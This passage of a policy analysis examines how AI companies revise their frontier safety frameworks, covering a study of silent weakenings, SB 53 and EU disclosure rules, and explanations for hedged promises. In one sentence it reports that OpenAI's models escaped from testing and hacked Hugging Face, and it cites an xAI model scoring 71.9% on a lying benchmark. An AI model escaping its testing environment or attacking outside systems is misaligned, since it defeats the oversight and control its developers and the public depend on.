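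A long explanation covers the changes that its writers think are important. A marked-up copy also shows the rest, because software can produce it by comparing the two texts, without anyone choosing what to mention. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. Of the 61 commitments compared, 56 were unchanged, four were weaker and one was new. The marked-up copy showed all five changes. A reader relying only on Anthropic's written summaries would have missed one of them and learned that another had changed, but not in which direction.

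Readers of a marked-up copy still have to work out which changes matter. Six of the fifteen marked passages in this one were only editorial. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite, such as version 3.0, would probably be mostly crossed-out text beside new text, so a list of changes would be more useful. Zhu gives the five marked-up revisions a silent rate of zero by definition, so the study can't show that readers notice more changes in them.

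The evidence that itemised logs are better than prose accounts is weaker. The strict rate was 61% for revisions with an itemised log and 70% for those with a prose account. There were only eight revisions, and assigning the labels at random would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 13% of the time. Zhu called the difference "suggestive" in September but reported it as not established after the recoding.

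### How far to trust the codes

One of Anthropic's Claude language models first coded 710 commitments. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Independent coding was important because Zhu had designed the rules and had a hypothesis about the result, but the independent coders were also Claude models. No person other than Zhu is known to have coded any of the commitments.

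Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Check | Is the change material? | Outcome | Announced, partly announced or silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeats of the first coding, against the final codes | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
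| Two other Claude models, on a sample of 50 | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |
| Blind recoding of 249 disputed commitments | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The two sets of codes agreed on 93% of those commitments, despite the low score of 0.43. The score is low because nearly all the changes were material, so chance alone would have produced disagreement on only about 12%. Dividing the observed 7% disagreement by 12% and subtracting the result from 1 gives roughly 0.4.

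The low figures in the last column are a bigger problem, because both silent rates depend on that judgement. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a promise to delete a model's weights if it couldn't secure them. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments" but didn't mention this promise. In September, Zhu cited the dropped promise as a change that Anthropic's account didn't identify. After the recoding it counted as announced, because Anthropic had described the whole class of changes and their direction, though coding it as silent is also defensible.

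Many other commitments also moved, mostly from silent to partly announced. This cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, because the strict rate counts silent and partly announced changes the same way.

Agreement among Claude models doesn't show that they are right, since they may make the same mistakes. Zhu's coding of the 2023 promise to pause is open to question because it matches that promise with a clause in version 2.0 about acting "promptly to reduce interim risk", although version 2.0 still had a narrower promise to pause training. A coder who chose the narrower promise as the counterpart might have recorded a smaller weakening.

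The best-supported finding is that most material changes to existing promises loosened them. The coders agreed well on outcomes, and recoding only moved the figure from 77% to 75%. It is also fairly safe to say that companies fully describe well under half of their changes, at least when a coder counts each commitment separately. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings narrowed from 25 percentage points to 18 after the recoding. It depends on the partly announced category, where coders agreed least, and the lenient rate could easily change again.

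Two human coders could settle much of this by repeating the check, because Zhu has published the texts, the rules, every code and the sample of 50.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California and the European Union both regulate revisions to safety frameworks. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must review their frameworks at least once a year and, if they make a "material modification", publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) notes, so each company has to decide which changes require a justification.

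Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company might break that rule by describing a weakened promise as a stronger one, but probably not by leaving a change out of an otherwise honest explanation.

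In Europe, the duties come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies choose to sign. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think one is no longer adequate, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. They must send each update to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, within five business days. The Code also calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. That goes further than the justification California requires, but companies don't have to list every change or say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

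Microsoft's clause, "to align with regulatory obligations," shows how little a justification can explain. It may be all the justification that California requires for that change. But the law sets a minimum of one review a year, and Microsoft was already promising two discussions, so it could have kept its old promise and still complied.

Companies' accounts didn't become more complete after the California law took effect on 1 January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law made a difference.

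### A list of every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The list would add little work, because a company has to know what it is changing anyway, and the eight revisions with an account averaged 49 material changes, which would fit on a few pages.

Zhu writes that a marked-up copy would satisfy this duty automatically, but a marked-up copy doesn't state the direction of a change. Requiring both the copy and a list of changes would be better, because readers could use the copy to find anything missing from the list. Companies would still decide which changes were material, and outsiders might disagree with them about mixed ones, but that would be more useful than nobody noticing the changes.

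Old versions would also have to stay public. In its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. The changelog's March 2026 entry begins "Revised risk tiers in Section 2.4 across all four systemic risk categories". The entry doesn't show whether the tiers became stricter or looser, and when Zhu looked for the earlier versions, Anthropic had taken them down.

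## Why company plans are hedged

Zhu measured how often companies loosen their promises, but did not study why they do it or why so many promises are vague to begin with. Companies and their critics have offered at least five explanations, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Nobody can yet measure the danger well | Vague thresholds, but firm promises about who decides and who checks |
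| A company that stops alone loses ground to careless rivals | Hedges on costly actions such as pausing, and support for rules that bind every company |
| A costly consequence tempts a company to deny that a model has crossed a threshold | Franker declarations once the consequence is cheaper |
| Precise promises create legal liability | More hedging once the law holds companies to their own frameworks |
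| A promise earns goodwill even if the company's conduct stays the same | Confident general language, few details, and little publicity for weakened promises |

All five could be true at once, and the reason a company gives needn't be its main one.

### Uncertain science

The strongest evidence for technical uncertainty is Anthropic's experience testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that passes a quick test of knowledge might still be little use to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic therefore supported a long trial in a wet lab, where people carry out real experiments, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies are also so slow that more powerful models are available by the time one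 ends.

Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of its policy, says that more than nine months after the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line that a model would clearly cross.

A company in this position has good reason to hedge about what its models can do, but less reason to hedge about what it will do. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could reach a definite decision despite unclear evidence because its rule was to treat an unclear case as a crossing.

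Uncertainty about biology also doesn't stop a company from naming an executive in charge of risk. If this uncertainty were the main cause of hedging, frameworks should be much firmer on governance than on risk analysis. SaferAI's median scores are almost the same, 20% for governance and 17% for risk analysis, though a framework combining the best existing promises would score 75% on governance and only 28% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low because most companies haven't adopted the mature practices that exist, while risk analysis scores may be low because the methods don't exist yet. The 28% is probably too low, which weakens the point about risk analysis but not the one about governance.

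The state of the science explains the differences between companies even less well. Anthropic scored 49% on governance, OpenAI 39%, xAI 19%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%, although all five are working with roughly the same science. The scores cover only published frameworks, so Google DeepMind may have better governance than it describes, but if so, it has chosen not to promise it publicly.

### Careless rivals

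Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause was that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead. Karnofsky also thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He expects the company that paused would look alarmist, because it couldn't yet prove the danger to anyone else. He also thinks a company that is winning a race is the most credible one to propose ending it without a winner.

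Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adopted escape clauses because of this argument. When METR proposed the frameworks in 2023, it suggested that a developer might keep scaling if rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk. The developer should first have tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. It should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

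METR's clause would require a company to raise an alarm, and Anthropic's clause of October 2024 came fairly close to those terms. OpenAI's clause requires nearly the opposite, a judgement that lowering its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Competition is a good explanation for the hedges on pausing. It doesn't explain why nine of twelve frameworks scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, since no rival gains much when a company appoints one. The five companies that Stelling and colleagues treat as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) also hold the top score on more criteria than chance would predict, although competition should make promises vaguest among the companies in the closest race. The other seven hold the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria, but would hold it on about 38 (65 × 7 ÷ 12) if all twelve were equally likely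 to lead on each one. Frontier companies also attract more scrutiny, which may push them toward clearer promises.

A company that hedges because of its rivals should also want a law that binds it and its rivals alike, but the evidence that companies want this is mixed. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 and praised it for requiring disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's models had just escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so embarrassment may explain the timing better than competition.

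In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that the draft might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some of what it would like to see passed. He said some ideas, such as those on the pace of development, were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and objects that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for.

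Mowshowitz has a point, because Anthropic says it can't safely bind itself alone, and a bill is the obvious place to ask for the rules it wants everyone to follow. Williams and Freund had already written, after the February rewrite, that Anthropic's lobbying didn't seem to go as far as its own reasoning implied, though they accepted that the political climate was difficult.

### Expensive thresholds

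Karnofsky's other argument is about honesty. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to meet stricter security standards. He thinks it could have met them only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by slowing down almost as much. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

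This testimony is useful because it is unflattering to his employer. It also fits Anthropic's declaration in November 2026, less than nine months after it removed the automatic consequence, that it had met its threshold for automated AI R&D. Anthropic based that declaration on expected progress, without waiting for proof.

Two other events fit less well. Anthropic made that threshold harder to meet in July, when crossing it already had few consequences. OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, even though its framework required a halt after that classification until suitable safeguards had been specified. But OpenAI writes the standard for ending such a halt, so the classification may have constrained it less than the wording suggests.

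Even if Karnofsky is right about the pressure, Anthropic could have kept the burdensome consequence and let an outside evaluator decide when a model had crossed the threshold. The pressure exists because the company that judges the test results also has to act on them. Anthropic might still have argued with the evaluator or withheld evidence, but its staff would have had less reason to fool themselves.

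Karnofsky would probably reply that the pause was a bad idea whoever triggered it, because one company pausing alone wouldn't make the world safer. If so, his point about honesty depends on the argument about rivals. Someone who thinks pausing alone would be worthwhile should respond to the pressure he describes by changing who decides whether to trigger a pause.

### Fines and lawsuits

SB 53 makes precise wording riskier. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. The law also protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risk if they report a violation, so a breach that outsiders couldn't see may still be discovered.

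The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, but the company chooses the approach. Suppose two companies each test 20 models only after their staff have started using them. One had promised to test every model before its staff used it, and the other had promised to test "as appropriate". If a court counted each model as a separate violation, the first company could owe up to $20 million, while the second might owe nothing.

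The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law counts as large. An analysis by the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch". Bad publicity from losing a case would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

It is also unclear how the fines will work, because the law leaves open what counts as violating a framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that California still has to choose how detailed the frameworks should be. If it requires detail, a vague framework could count as a violation, and the law would stop rewarding vagueness. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, so the choice matters outside California.

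Older law also gives companies a reason to be vague. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the American ban on deceptive business practices, has long brought cases against companies that broke specific promises in their privacy policies. But courts usually excuse puffery, meaning praise too general for a reasonable person to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out a claim by a health insurer's shareholders, who had relied on its general statements about the importance of obeying the rules. Courts would probably also excuse "We take safety seriously," but they might not excuse a specific promise such as "We test every model before release."

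SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies beyond the framework, so it could cover a blog post. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. That exemption would probably protect a company that sincerely promised to pause and later changed its mind, but not one that claimed to have run tests it never ran.

Going public adds another risk. A 1995 federal law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, protects many forecasts and plans from investors' lawsuits if the company includes meaningful warnings with them. The law doesn't protect statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Courts may still excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings, so a company preparing to list has a strong reason to include them. Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures,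 including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

Securities law discourages companies from promising that things will go well, but it can also make them more specific about bad news, because it punishes them for hiding that things might go badly. Anthropic, for example, amended its filing twice in about two weeks to update what it said about the AI R&D threshold.

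Liability is a poor explanation for hedges that predate California's SB 53, which was enacted on 29 September 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had escape clauses by then, and Karnofsky had begun arguing for Anthropic's rewrite seven months earlier, in February. Zhu traced twelve revisions and found that 78% of the changes made to existing promises before the law took effect loosened them, compared with 72% of those made afterwards, but twelve revisions are too few to show much either way. Lawyers may well have more influence on the next round of frameworks than they had on the last.

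### Anthropic's two documents

If companies fear liability, they might put modest promises in the text a court can enforce and keep their ambitions elsewhere. Anthropic's documents seem to be divided this way. In December 2025, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other rules, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026.

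In the same announcement, Anthropic praised the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. About two months later, it dropped its promise to pause, the most demanding promise it had made. The law did nothing to preserve that promise. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's praise, because the company dropped the promise openly and a pause isn't a transparency practice.

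The two documents are connected. The new definition of the AI R&D threshold took effect in the voluntary policy on 8 July 2026, and on 24 July Anthropic revised the compliance framework to match. It had made a similar adjustment in June. Zhu also found that Anthropic had moved some promises about security audits from the voluntary policy into the compliance framework, where they may be easier to enforce. Anthropic didn't mention the move in its account of the rewrite.

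Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may be legally enforceable even though it is labelled "voluntary". SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and on a plain reading the policy also fits that definition. The Attorney General could argue that Anthropic has to comply with both documents, and Anthropic could answer that it has designated one of them as its framework under the law. So the arrangement shows that Anthropic sorts its promises by legal status, but it doesn't show that all the demanding ones are unenforceable.

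### Credit for promising

A promise may help a company attract staff, reassure customers or persuade legislators that a law isn't needed, even if its engineers work much as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, which means that an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure but keeps its daily work separate from it.

Zhu compares decoupling with structural secrecy, an idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In a large organisation each specialist sees only part of the work, so the people who write a change log record what they meant to change and miss the rest. Structural secrecy would therefore leave gaps in the log, but only decoupling gives a reason to expect those gaps to favour the company. In Zhu's figures they tend to do so on the strict reading, but only slightly on the lenient one.

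Some promises are weak for more mundane reasons. Karnofsky says the threshold at which Anthropic must get an external review would ideally have been lower. It is where it is partly because the staff didn't have time to refine it.

Researchers have more data on climate promises. In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used a language model to sort the climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports into specific and vague ones. Companies with a larger share of vague commitments tended to have faster-growing emissions and more negative press. Companies that publicly supported a voluntary disclosure scheme tended to make vaguer commitments, while those under direct pressure from investors tended to make more specific ones. These are correlations, so a company might be vague because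 its emissions are growing, rather than the reverse.

Companies seem to face few consequences for breaking a specific climate promise. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. Of these, 9% missed their targets and another 31% stopped mentioning them. Announcing the targets had brought better press and higher environmental ratings, but missing them brought no significant reaction from investors or the media.

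AI companies probably can't expect so little attention. A watchdog can follow twelve frameworks much more closely than a thousand emissions targets, and both the Midas Project and sixty British parliamentarians complained publicly when they thought AI companies had broken their word. But AI risk has no standard unit as emissions do, so nobody can yet check whether the companies with the vaguest safety frameworks have the fastest-growing risks. This makes decoupling harder to prove in AI, even if it is just as common.

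### The case for flexibility

Karnofsky also defends flexible wording on its merits, and he draws on what he saw at Anthropic.

A precise promise can commit a company to the wrong target. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on protecting its model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

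Keeping a promise can also take effort away from better safety work, because the people who carry out a safety policy are often the ones who care most about safety and could be doing other work. When Anthropic began preparing for the level above ASL-3, Karnofsky says, the requirements were so daunting that staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope they wouldn't have to comply soon. He thinks a target works best if it is ambitious but achievable.

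Companies can also game a precise promise. xAI said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

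A company that trained or chose models to pass might well score just under the limit, though the score could be a coincidence. But the case also supports making precise promises. Anyone could compare 71.9 with 50 and ask xAI to explain itself. If xAI had promised only "appropriate honesty", they would have had no number to compare 71.9 with. That has roughly been the situation since June 2026, when xAI replaced the number with general criteria.

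### Precise promises that can change

Most of Karnofsky's examples are promises to reach a particular standard of safety. A company can leave the standard open and still be exact about procedure by saying when it will decide, what it will publish and who will check.

Two rules in SB 53 are good models for this. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new frontier model, whatever methods it used. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets in writing. The first rule would probably have settled the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro if it had been in force, because "deploy" includes making a model available to outsiders. Google could still have argued that an experimental release was mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts.

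A company can follow a procedure and still produce a useless document. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in Anthropic's policy forces its Risk Reports to be good. He hopes outsiders will compare different companies' reports and embarrass the companies that write the worst ones. That could work, but only if several companies publish reports on the same subjects.

Companies could also promise to explain exceptions. If xAI's framework had required it to publish any exemption and the reasons for it on the day of release, xAI could still have released its coding model, and readers could have judged the reasons at once. Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks a company should pause alone, and says he may adapt it for publication. Anthropic could publish something similar as guidance rather than a promise. If those circumstances then arose and Anthropic didn't pause, outsiders could ask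 what had changed.

It would help if readers could tell a document's promises from its aspirations. METR (2025) has colour-coded the parts of a framework that derive from the European code, from SB 53 and from neither. A company could mark its own framework in the same way, with another label for goals, to separate its ambitions from its legal duties without needing two documents.

Someone else should have a say in decisions that are expensive for the company. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability. They also suggest that Anthropic promise to work with outside reviewers once suitable ones exist, which would give people a reason to set up such organisations. Karnofsky had reservations about requiring reviews early, because a reviewer could criticise the company based on secrets it can't discuss publicly, and few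 organisations are free of ties to its staff. He wrote that before METR began working inside Anthropic, and METR has since shown that at least one organisation can publish serious criticism without revealing company secrets.

A notice period would address last-minute changes. A company could promise not to loosen a safeguard in the 90 days before the safeguard first applies, unless the board publishes its reasons. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard or have its board publicly explain the change.
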